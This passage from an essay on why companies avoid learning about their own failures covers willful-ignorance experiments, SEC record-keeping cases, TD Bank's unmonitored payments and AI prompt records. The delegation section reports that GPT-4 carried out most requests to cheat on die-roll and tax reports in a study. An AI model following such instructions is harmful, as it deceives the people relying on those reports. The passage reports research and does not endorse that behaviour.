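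*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines how lawyers respond to this risk. It draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with breaches, and finds that lawyers often take charge of the investigation and hire the investigators themselves. To protect confidentiality, some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security. They may also limit what the investigators tell the company's technical staff and its insurer.

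Lawyers have a reason to leave out recommendations. If a report lists ten fixes and the company makes only seven before the next breach, the other three become strong evidence of carelessness. But engineers then have to repair the system without a full account of what failed. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that this happens and why, but they can't establish how often it happens or how many later breaches a written report would have prevented.

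Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has happened in cyber insurance, and that there is "no reason to think AI will be immune". The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in thorough incident reports, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

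The comparison is closest for serious incidents. If the refund agent sent thousands of order histories to strangers, the retailer would have an ordinary data breach, and the same lawyers would probably run the investigation in the same way. Trout and colleagues want such an investigation to cover the company's decisions as well as the software, including whether the company ignored warnings from testing and whether it monitored the agent adequately. A defense lawyer would be especially reluctant to have findings about those decisions in writing.

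It is weaker for everyday errors. A retailer won't hire outside lawyers over a mistake about one kettle, and a weekly review it carries out to run its business isn't privileged, even if a lawyer receives a copy. Lawyers can still influence that review before any incident by advising staff to report problems by phone, or to record that they checked 50 conversations without noting what they found. An agent's log also preserves more evidence than many breached networks do, so an outside expert could reconstruct much of what happened without the company's own analysis. That helps injured customers, but it also gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against keeping the log.

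Privilege can also encourage a company to investigate. The retailer's head of customer service may be more willing to have the January refusals fully reviewed if a lawyer commissions the review and the results stay confidential. The retailer could then correct the returns policy and repay the 400 customers without giving them a written admission of fault. But other companies using the same vendor's agent would learn nothing from the review, and the retailer's own staff might get a new instruction with no explanation of what had gone wrong.

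## Do people avoid information that would oblige them to act?

In the refund agent calculations, a company avoids looking because its log could cost it money in court. But people also avoid information when they face no legal risk, apparently because knowing would make it harder to be selfish. Economists and psychologists have studied this for about twenty years, mostly with versions of one simple game.

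### Six dollars or five

In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), one person chose between two payments, A and B, for themselves and an anonymous partner. In the open game, A paid the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while B paid them $5 each. About three-quarters of choosers picked B, giving up $1 so that the partner would get $4 more.

In the hidden game, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but the partner's payment depended on which of two equally likely versions they were playing:

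| | Conflict version: chooser / partner | Harmony version: chooser / partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

Choosers could click a button to find out which version it was, at no charge. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Of the people who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took the $6.

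Being kind cost little in this game. Someone who always clicked and then chose whichever option paid the partner $5 would earn an average of $5.50 instead of $6, and the partner would be sure of $5 instead of averaging $3.

People may not click a button for reasons other than wanting to avoid information. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested these explanations by replacing the button with two paper folders, one showing the partner's payments and one hiding them. Choosers had to open one, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what.

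| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Took the $6 in the open game | 26% | 22% |
| Stayed ignorant in the hidden game | 44% | 53% |
| Took the $6 in the hidden game, conflict version | 63% | 78% |

Larson and Capra studied only 54 students, half of whom made choices, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, about half the choosers deliberately opened the folder that contained no information.

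Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests, more kindly, that some of them sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain of the consequences. A manager could likewise believe that the duty to refund customers starts only when the company knows whom it owes. Legal duties that begin once a company has "identified" a problem somewhat encourage this view.

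### How often people choose not to know

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of these experiments, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could choose whether to learn the consequences for their partner, 40% stayed ignorant. Only 39% chose generously in that version, compared with 55% when the consequences were shown. Linh Vu, the lead author, summarizes the results in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

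*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that ignorance rates vary widely around the average, from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. Some of this variation makes sense, because people avoid information less when it is cheaper to get or when being fair costs them less. It is harder to explain why researchers found no effect in Norwegian samples, in some donation experiments or in games built on trust, and why small changes to the wording of the question can make a large difference.

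The default matters too. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. Larson and Capra's folders also required an active choice, yet ignorance remained common, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If it carries over to companies, managers would pay more attention to a weekly list of refusals sent to their inbox than to a log they have to ask for.

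People may also be more willing to learn the facts when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse. The British Psychological Society describes two studies in which participants revealed how altruistic they felt they were before saying whether they wanted the information. After that, they could no longer pretend that they would have been generous if they had known, and about 80% wanted the information.

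### Excuse or inattention?

A participant who doesn't click the button may be looking for an excuse or may not be paying attention. The fall in generosity doesn't show which, because inattention alone could have caused it. If 40% of participants had skipped the button at random and then all taken the $6, generosity would have fallen from 55% to 33%, more than it actually did.

Vu compared people who had chosen to look at the information with people whom the experimenters had told. Those who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous. If distraction were the only reason people didn't look, the two groups would have been about equally generous. Vu infers that the less generous people were avoiding the information, at least partly because they wanted an excuse.

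tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, think it is premature to conclude that ignorance is mainly selfish. Once a chooser has decided not to look, A is the obvious choice for anyone, since both options give the partner $3 on average and A gives the chooser a dollar more. They asked the same people to make three kinds of decision, each with some payments hidden at first:

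| Decision | Possible reasons for not looking | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Divide money between yourself and a charity | Excuse, dislike of hard choices, inattention | 22.5% |
| Divide money between two charities | Dislike of hard choices, inattention | 20.4% |
| Pick the option that gives one charity more and costs nobody anything | Inattention | 13.5% |

People ignored the information almost as often when their own money wasn't at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues attribute 41% of the ignorance in the first decision to people who ignored the information only when they stood to gain, 19% to people who also ignored it when choosing between charities, and 33% to people who ignored everything. The 41% probably overstates how much excuse-seeking changed what people did. Only about half of that group, accounting for roughly a fifth of all the ignorance, were generous when the payments were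 visible and selfish when they could avoid seeing them. Most of the others took the money either way.

Their personality data also weaken Vu's test. People who ignored the third decision, even though they had nothing to gain by doing so, scored lower on measures of honesty and concern for others. If inattentive people are less generous anyway, inattention could produce some of the 7-point gap.

Excuse-seeking is real, but it probably explains less of people's ignorance than the early experiments suggested. The customers owed money for their kettles are no better off if the Friday reviewer was distracted than if he preferred not to know, but the remedy differs. A reminder or a clearer report should help a distracted reviewer but not one who is avoiding the answer. Distraction and avoidance can also be hard to tell apart. Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues, in *Willful inattention*, argue that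 people sometimes pay less attention to information in plain sight because they would rather not take it in. For example, a reviewer who prefers not to know could open all 60 refusals and skim past the order dates.

### Do observers accept the excuse?

Ignorance is more useful if other people judge it leniently. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added an observer who could punish the chooser after seeing the choice and the payments. When the partner was treated unfairly, observers punished ignorant choosers less than those who had looked and done the same thing, but when the outcome wasn't unfair, they punished ignorant choosers more.

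Courts mostly follow the lenient half of this pattern. If nobody is harmed, there is usually no claim, so a company that didn't look pays nothing. A fine for failing to monitor, whatever the outcome, would be closer to the other half.

*A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews later research and finds that people blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than the innocently unaware. In one study, participants read about a CEO who launched a harmful product. If he had deliberately avoided learning about the harm, they thought it more likely that he would have launched the product even if he had known. People also assign less blame when the information was hard to get, which fits Sarch's view that the effort of looking matters.

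The willful blindness doctrine is harsher than most people's intuitions because it treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But it is also more lenient in one way, because *Global-Tech* requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. Kirfel and colleagues cite research in which people blamed someone who merely suspected involvement in a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. A jury might therefore be too forgiving of the manager who switched off the log in January and too severe on the managers who never built one in May.

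### Would managers behave like students?

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who each made one decision, alone, with a few dollars at stake. They knew what the hidden information could be and how likely each possibility was. A manager at the retailer has to guess what the log might contain, and reading it takes hours of staff time.

The effect could be larger or smaller in a company. People avoid information more when fairness costs more, and the retailer has £34,000 at stake, but little of that money would go to the head of customer service. Dealing with the same customers and regulators for years should make ignorance less attractive, since they eventually stop trusting someone who repeatedly seems uninformed. Lawyers could reduce the effect by insisting on a review, or increase it by advising against a written one.

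Working in a group probably makes things worse. Dana and colleagues ran a version with two choosers, in which the partner got the unfair payment only if both chose it. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a person deciding alone, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). At the retailer, the marketing manager, the head of customer service and the Friday reviewer could each have caught the Christmas error, but each could reasonably have thought it was someone else's job.

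Managers may only need to appear ignorant. In the experiment reported in *Plausible Deniability and Cooperation in Trust Games*, some players knew how their choice would affect their partner, and knew that the partner didn't know that they knew. This tempted players who would otherwise have been trustworthy to let their partner down. A manager who reads the log, discusses it by phone and writes nothing down seems to be in much the same position.

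These experiments did not measure how often companies avoid information, so the 40% figure should not be applied to them. They do suggest that some managers still wouldn't want to look even if the legal penalty for knowing were removed.

### Delegating to people and machines

People can also distance themselves from a selfish act by having someone else do it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had people either share money with a recipient themselves or hire another participant to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, often close to nothing. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let the people who lost out punish those responsible, and found that delegating an unfair choice shifted much of the punishment to the person who carried it out. An AI agent can't be punished in this way, so the blame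 might fall on the deployer or the vendor instead.

The most relevant experiments with AI are in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents. The real rolls added up to 35. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to use one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

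| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Picked example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without telling the program to report a false number. The researchers assigned people to each method at random, so dishonest people choosing the dial can't explain the result. In a second study, delegating was optional, and the percentages were similar among the roughly half who chose to delegate. The 15% figure may make participants look slightly more dishonest than they were, though. Any setting short of full accuracy could inflate the total, so someone who left the dial near the middle without much thought would presumably count as a cheat.

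The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as companies usually do with today's agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, people wanted machines to declare a slightly smaller share of their earnings than humans (82.9% versus 85.0%). Vague goals seem to have encouraged cheating much more than delegating to a machine did in itself.

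The bigger difference was in how often human and AI agents complied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, people carried out 42% of requests to cheat fully in the die game, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The people who refused did so even though they could earn a bonus for following the instructions. Of six safeguards, explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions worked best, but such warnings were less effective on the three other models tested than on GPT-4. All four models are now outdated, so these compliance rates may not apply to the agents companies use today.

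Human refusals also give managers information. A clerk who won't turn away customers with valid claims has to tell somebody, and the manager then knows that the policy denies valid claims. An agent that complies gives no such warning unless someone reads its log.

Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether people would read a log of their agent's actions, since nobody in the main studies had to decide whether to check the agent's work. They note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. How much that evidence reveals depends partly on the instruction. Suppose a retailer has promised to accept Christmas returns after 30 days. If it tells its agent to refuse every return after 30 days, the log contains an order that contradicts the promise. If it tells the agent to "keep refund costs down" and the agent refuses the same customers, the instruction looks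 harmless. A rule that makes companies record their instructions, but not what the agent then did, could therefore reward them for being vague.

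## How did record-keeping duties work out in finance?

American brokers have had to keep records of their business communications since the 1930s, and American banks must watch their customers' payments and report suspicious ones. Their history shows how companies facing billions of dollars in penalties decided how much to monitor.

### What a broker has to keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sets the main record-keeping rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve all communications they send or receive, including internal memos, that relate to their "business as such", most for at least three years. Diamond and Sheridan point out in *AI Prompts and Responses* that the SEC has never clearly explained what counts as a communication or what "business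 as such" means.

Brokers must also review their staff's written messages. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its staff, and that system must include this review. A firm would therefore break the rule if it stored every email without reviewing any.

The EU's AI Act has a gap that lets a deployer leave its logs with a vendor. The SEC has also partly closed this gap in its own rules by requiring a cloud company that holds a broker's records to file a promise to give the SEC access to them. In its letter *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers, asks the SEC to abolish this requirement and to create safe harbors for firms that make a decent effort to keep messages.

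### Business on personal phones

The first large case came in December 2021. JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that its employees had often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that it had kept none of those messages. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) reports that the practice was firm-wide, that nobody hid it, and that it included managing directors and other senior supervisors whose job was to enforce the policy. The firm paid the SEC $125 million, and the CFTC (2021), which regulates derivatives, ordered it to pay another $75 million.

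The SEC then investigated the rest of the industry. In September 2022 it announced settlements worth $1.1 billion with 15 large broker-dealers and one affiliated investment adviser, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). By the SEC's count, it brought 95 of these "off-channel" actions from fiscal year 2022 on and collected $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action.

Firms that reported their own violations paid much smaller penalties. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that some paid 10% of what comparable firms paid. In August 2024 the SEC settled with 26 firms for $392.75 million. Three of them had reported themselves, and Seward & Kissel (2024), another law firm, lists their penalties as $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million. The other 23 paid about $16.6 million each on average, though some of that difference may come from the size of the firms. A month later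 the investment bank Qatalyst Partners paid nothing, although its senior leaders had taken part and the failures had continued after the JPMorgan case. The SEC's enforcement director said this was because Qatalyst had reported itself and fixed the problem, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Fines 11 More Firms for Recordkeeping Failures*.

A 90% discount is well above the 58% at which looking and reporting became worthwhile for the refund retailer in the earlier invented example. Yet only three of the 26 firms in the August 2024 group had reported themselves, and only one of the 12 in a later group that together paid more than $63 million, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*. Many firms had probably lost the chance to report themselves, because the SEC announced further investigations on the day of the JPMorgan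 settlement and a firm can't volunteer what the SEC has already asked about.

Firms also found the discount for self-reporting hard to predict. The day before the Qatalyst settlement, an adviser called Atom Investors also avoided a penalty after reporting itself. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the order for not explaining why Atom had done better than other firms that reported themselves. Jones Day's *SEC Reaffirms Importance of Self-Reporting and Cooperation, but Benefits Remain Ambiguous* (2024) had raised much the same concern earlier that year. A company has to decide whether to report before it knows what penalty it will face, so an unexplained discount encourages less reporting than its size suggests.

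### Evasion or convenience?

Most of the evidence suggests that staff moved to personal phones because it was easier. Clients were on WhatsApp, and sending a quick message was less trouble than using a recorded system. Staff also texted their supervisors this way, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were trying to hide something from them. The JPMorgan messages began at least two years before the pandemic, so working from home doesn't explain them either.

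Some people surely did use private channels to hide things. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it charged the firms, cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example. But the charges were for failing to keep messages, so the SEC did not have to establish what the messages contained.

Convenience may explain why a banker texts a client, but the firms' own behavior is harder to explain that way. At JPMorgan, senior supervisors did the same for almost three years. When the SEC sent the firm subpoenas and requests for documents, the firm often didn't search its employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that this delayed the SEC's access to evidence and in some cases ended that access permanently. Whatever its motive, the firm benefited from the missing records.

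The SEC could also penalize the firms without proving the kind of intent that an adverse inference requires, because a broker breaks Rule 17a-4 simply by not having the message. An advantage of a specific duty to record is that nobody has to distinguish evasive firms from lazy ones.

### The SEC changes its mind

The SEC's new leadership has disowned the campaign. Its April 2026 statement, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), says the off-channel cases and two groups of crypto and dealer cases "identified no direct investor harm". It calls them a misallocation of resources and a misinterpretation of the law. The fund industry agrees, and ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls the penalties on asset managers vastly disproportionate.

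The criticism has some force, since $2.3 billion is a large penalty for failing to keep messages that may have been mostly routine. But the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the SEC would have had to look for it partly in the messages that the firms hadn't kept.

According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". The old rule still applies for now. Diamond and Sheridan note that in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a firm's argument that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague. FINRA has also kept punishing firms for missing records. It fined Ally Invest $850,000 in October 2025 after the firm lost more than 22 million messages because of technical errors, according to InvestmentNews'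 *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

A broker deciding today how many records to keep has to guess who will run the SEC several years from now. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* points out that the SEC usually has at least five years to bring a case, so new leaders could punish conduct that the present ones would ignore. That risk should make careful firms keep their record-keeping systems running. A firm under pressure to cut costs this year may cut back on record-keeping anyway and risk a penalty later.

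### The bank that didn't look

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, is the clearest case of a company that saved money by not checking its customers' payments. Like any bank, it had to record those payments to know its customers' balances. It also had to check them for signs of money laundering, but it didn't check most of them.

Large banks look for suspicious payments with software that compares payments against rules describing suspicious patterns, called "scenarios". When a payment matches, an analyst reviews the alert, and the bank reports the payment to the government if it still looks suspicious. From about 2011, TD Bank's software ignored electronic transfers between American banks, most checks, and transfers between TD accounts. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted was true, the software did not screen 14.6 billion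 transactions, not all of them risky, between January 2018 and April 2024. They were worth more than $18.3 trillion and made up 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

The bank's managers knew about the gap. In 2012 the bank raised its own risk rating for domestic electronic transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed new monitoring scenarios to cover them, but an executive refused. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success. Between 2014 and late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine.

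Cost was the main reason. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits grew by about 26%. Each alert costs money because an analyst has to review it, so almost all of the few changes the bank made to its scenarios were designed to produce fewer alerts. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge of the work listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement. This supports Coffee's point that managers may gain from ignorance that harms the company.

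Some of TD's monitoring was in place but had almost no chance of flagging anything. TD introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and in 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. Those scenarios flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days. The bank admitted that the activity these scenarios were set to flag effectively couldn't happen. In 2021, TD's executives told a regulator that they were monitoring Zelle.

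TD also produced reports that no one read carefully. Da Ying Sze moved about $470 million through the bank, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Reports to the executive responsible for compliance repeatedly identified companies in his network. She said she hadn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient. Her only comment on one of these reports was to ask for it quarterly instead of monthly, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives banks' suspicious-activity reports.

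In October 2024 TD Bank and its American parent pleaded guilty. The Justice Department's announcement, which the IRS published as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), lists a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion and required an outside consultant to review the bank's past transactions for any it should have reported. The total was $3.1 billion after the agencies credited some payments against each other, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The bank also had to accept an outside monitor and cap the assets of its US banks at $434 billion, as Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports.

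The $3.1 billion penalty works out to a little over $300 million for each of the nearly ten years covered by the plea. Unless TD saved more than that by not looking, it lost money, even before counting the cap on its growth. Its managers may have expected a smaller penalty, since TD's previous one, in 2013, was only $37.5 million. That penalty was for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. In that case the software had produced plenty of alerts, but the bank had failed to act on them in time.

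TD admitted to avoiding alerts because of the cost of monitoring, while the motive Arlen describes is fear of creating evidence. The two motives are close when the law requires a bank to act on what it knows, because every alert TD avoided was also one it didn't have to investigate and perhaps report.

Two features of the law allowed such a heavy punishment. First, failing to monitor was itself the offense, so prosecutors didn't have to prove what each missing alert would have revealed. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* explains that the fine was based on up to $500,000 for each day without an adequate program, so the bank owed more the longer it delayed. Second, FinCEN's civil penalties require a "willful" violation, but reckless disregard is enough to meet that standard. A bank can't defend itself by arguing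 that it never believed any particular payment was very probably criminal, which would be a good defense under *Global-Tech*.

TD had no alerts for most of its payments, but it still left evidence in its employees' rejected proposals, its executives' self-assessments and many chat messages. In one message from October 2021, a manager wrote that criminals must see the bank as an "easy target".

### Crying wolf

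A bank must file a suspicious-activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. TD Bank failed to file reports on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog.

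Under federal law, a customer can't successfully sue a bank for telling the government about a transaction, and the bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report. This immunity removes one risk of reporting, though a bank can still be penalized for bad monitoring. Since reporting is safer than staying silent, a bank with doubts about a payment has good reason to report it.

That can lead to the opposite of TD's failure. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts argues that heavy fines for missed reports can make banks report so much that the reports lose their value. In the simplest version, a bank reports a payment if the chance that it is criminal times the expected penalty for missing it exceeds the cost of a report. If a report costs $200 and the expected penalty is $20,000, the bank reports any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the penalty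 rises to $2 million, it reports anything above 0.01%.

The government can't investigate every report, so the extra reports make the useful ones harder to find. In a hypothetical example, a bank sees 10,000 unusual payments, of which 100 are money laundering, and investigators have time for 200 cases.

| | Bank reports the most suspicious payments | Bank reports every unusual payment |
|---|---|---|
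| Reports filed | 200 | 10,000 |
| Reports of real laundering | 80 | 100 |
| Cases investigated | 200 | 200 |
| Launderers caught | 80 | 2 |

The second bank has technically told the government more, and it can't be fined for having missed anything. But it has left officials, who know its customers less well, to tell good payments from bad ones. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to filter their reports.

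As evidence, Takáts points out that American banks filed many more reports after fines rose in the early 2000s, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model but isn't strong proof, because the government moved many investigators to terrorism cases after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions regardless of the reports' quality.

TD's history shows that the same company can avoid looking at some activity and raise too many alarms about the rest. Its software ignored most payments, but outdated settings produced so many alerts on the others that, as a consultant found in 2019, staff struggled to focus on the risky customers. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. It also sometimes kept serving customers it had reported. FinCEN describes a brokerage firm that TD reported both before and after deciding in October 2018 to close its accounts,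 which stayed open until July 2019.

AI agents could make over-reporting worse, because software can write reports at almost no cost. A deployer facing a large penalty for every unreported incident might find it cheapest to forward every odd log entry to the regulator. A duty to report therefore needs some penalty for useless reports, or at least a threshold that requires someone to think before sending one.

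### What a confession is worth

Suspicious-activity reports are mostly about customers, but the Justice Department also rewards companies for reporting their own crimes. Under its Criminal Division's Corporate Enforcement Policy, as revised in May 2025, a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly will not be prosecuted if there are no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or widespread misconduct. It must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. This is more lenient than Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime, in which even a company that did everything right pays a substantial penalty.

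A company that discloses but doesn't qualify for that treatment can still get up to 75% off its fine, while one that cooperates only after being caught can get up to 50% off. TD hadn't disclosed anything voluntarily, and prosecutors thought it had been slow to raise some concerns during the investigation, so it got 20% off. Its fine would have been about $1.79 billion without that reduction and about $450 million with a 75% reduction, so coming forward early might have saved the bank another $1 billion or nearly that on the fine alone. Its managers had something to disclose, since the compliance executive knew by 2017 that the software was missing checks, but nobody told FinCEN how large the gaps were.

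The policy's timing rules give companies a more direct reason to report misconduct than to look for it. To qualify for the discount, a company must come forward reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct and before the government is about to find out. A company that knows and waits can fail the first condition, but the time limit doesn't start for a company that avoids finding out. The discount gives a company a reason to look mainly when someone else might reveal the problem first, such as an employee, a rival or, in a bank's case, a money launderer who decides to cooperate.

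### Is a prompt a record?

Brokers now use AI agents, but the SEC and FINRA have not yet settled which of the agents' activities a firm must record. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that neither has adopted record-retention requirements specific to AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It says monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" and firms may want to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but it requires neither. Still, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging as an emerging "baseline expectation", so a firm without logs may have trouble in its next inspection.

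Lawyers disagree mainly about whether a prompt to an AI system is more like a web search or a message to a colleague. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) notes that firms haven't historically treated internet searches as records, whereas Rule 17a-4 covers internal messages. Diamond and Sheridan give the example of a compliance officer who has ChatGPT draft a supervision policy and keeps none of the exchange. The policy turns out to have gaps, and FINRA asks who wrote it.

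Diamond and Sheridan find good arguments on both sides of whether a financial firm must keep the prompts and responses when its staff use AI to write a compliance policy. One argument against is that a prompt is a command to software rather than a communication, and nobody saves the formulas they type into a spreadsheet. The policy may also fall outside the firm's "business as such". One argument for keeping the exchange is that FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells the public as the firm's own communication. The record would also show how carefully the firm had designed its policy, and without it staff could hide their shortcuts. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to allow only approved AI systems that save prompts and responses.

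The argument from purpose seems the strongest. If the rule exists so that regulators can reconstruct how a firm made its decisions, whether it covers an exchange with an AI system should depend on what the exchange was used for. By that test, drafting a policy with an AI system is much closer to asking a colleague than to looking up a phone number. The rule fits an agent's actions less well. Separate rules require brokers to record orders and trades whoever places them, so there is a record when an agent trades. But an agent that reads a customer's complaint and decides it isn't worth passing on may leave no record, much like the refund agent that refused to pay for a kettle.

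Keeping prompts also carries a risk. Diamond and Sheridan cite *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court in New York held in February 2026 that documents a defendant had obtained from an AI system weren't privileged, even if he later gave them to his lawyers. Employees who ask an AI system whether their firm has broken the law may therefore be creating evidence that can be used against the firm.

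Firms seem to record what customers can see and improvise on the rest. In *AI compliance*, a September 2026 discussion, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) describe regulators as "deliberately vague" because they don't want to hold back a new technology. Anthony Diana, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks it is hard to deny that a firm must capture a chatbot's conversations with customers. He says most firms are probably taking the risk of not capturing conversations with agents that staff use internally, though some keep the data longer in their ordinary office software in case regulators ask. The law firm Duane Morris thinks firms are moving toward treating AI interactions as records. Both accounts come from lawyers describing their clients and neither includes a count, so it is unclear how many firms keep records of internal use.

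In the off-channel cases, bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp because it was convenient, even though it broke the rules. This suggests that firms could also lose records of instructions to AI agents if prompts don't count as communications they must keep. Giving a task to an agent instead of a junior colleague would be just as convenient, and legal, but the instructions would no longer be kept in the firm's email archive for three years.

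## Does protecting those who report make companies look harder?

Banks mostly report on their customers, but regulators in aviation and environmental protection have tried to get people and companies to report their own failures by promising to punish them less. America's road-safety regulator orders carmakers to report crashes and makes no such promise. All these schemes have produced plenty of reports, but there is much less evidence that they made companies look harder for problems.

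### Pilots who write to NASA

If an airline pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude but lands safely, the pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, started the program in 1975. It decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, so NASA, which can't punish pilots, receives them.

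The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. NASA's staff delete anything that could identify the pilot or the other people involved. They return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, with a time stamp, and keep no copy. The FAA may not use the report against the pilot. If it hears about the climb from another source, such as the controller, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or a suspension if all of these are true:

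- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot isn't competent to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

People who report crimes or accidents also lose their anonymity. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the national accident investigators, with the names left on.

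This arrangement largely removes what Arlen and Kraakman called the liability enhancement effect. Filing a report doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out about the climb, and it protects the pilot from suspension if the FAA finds out anyway. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that companies would trust officials to ignore a wrong they knew about. Pilots don't need that trust when they file, because NASA doesn't tell the officials who filed the report. According to the FAA, there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

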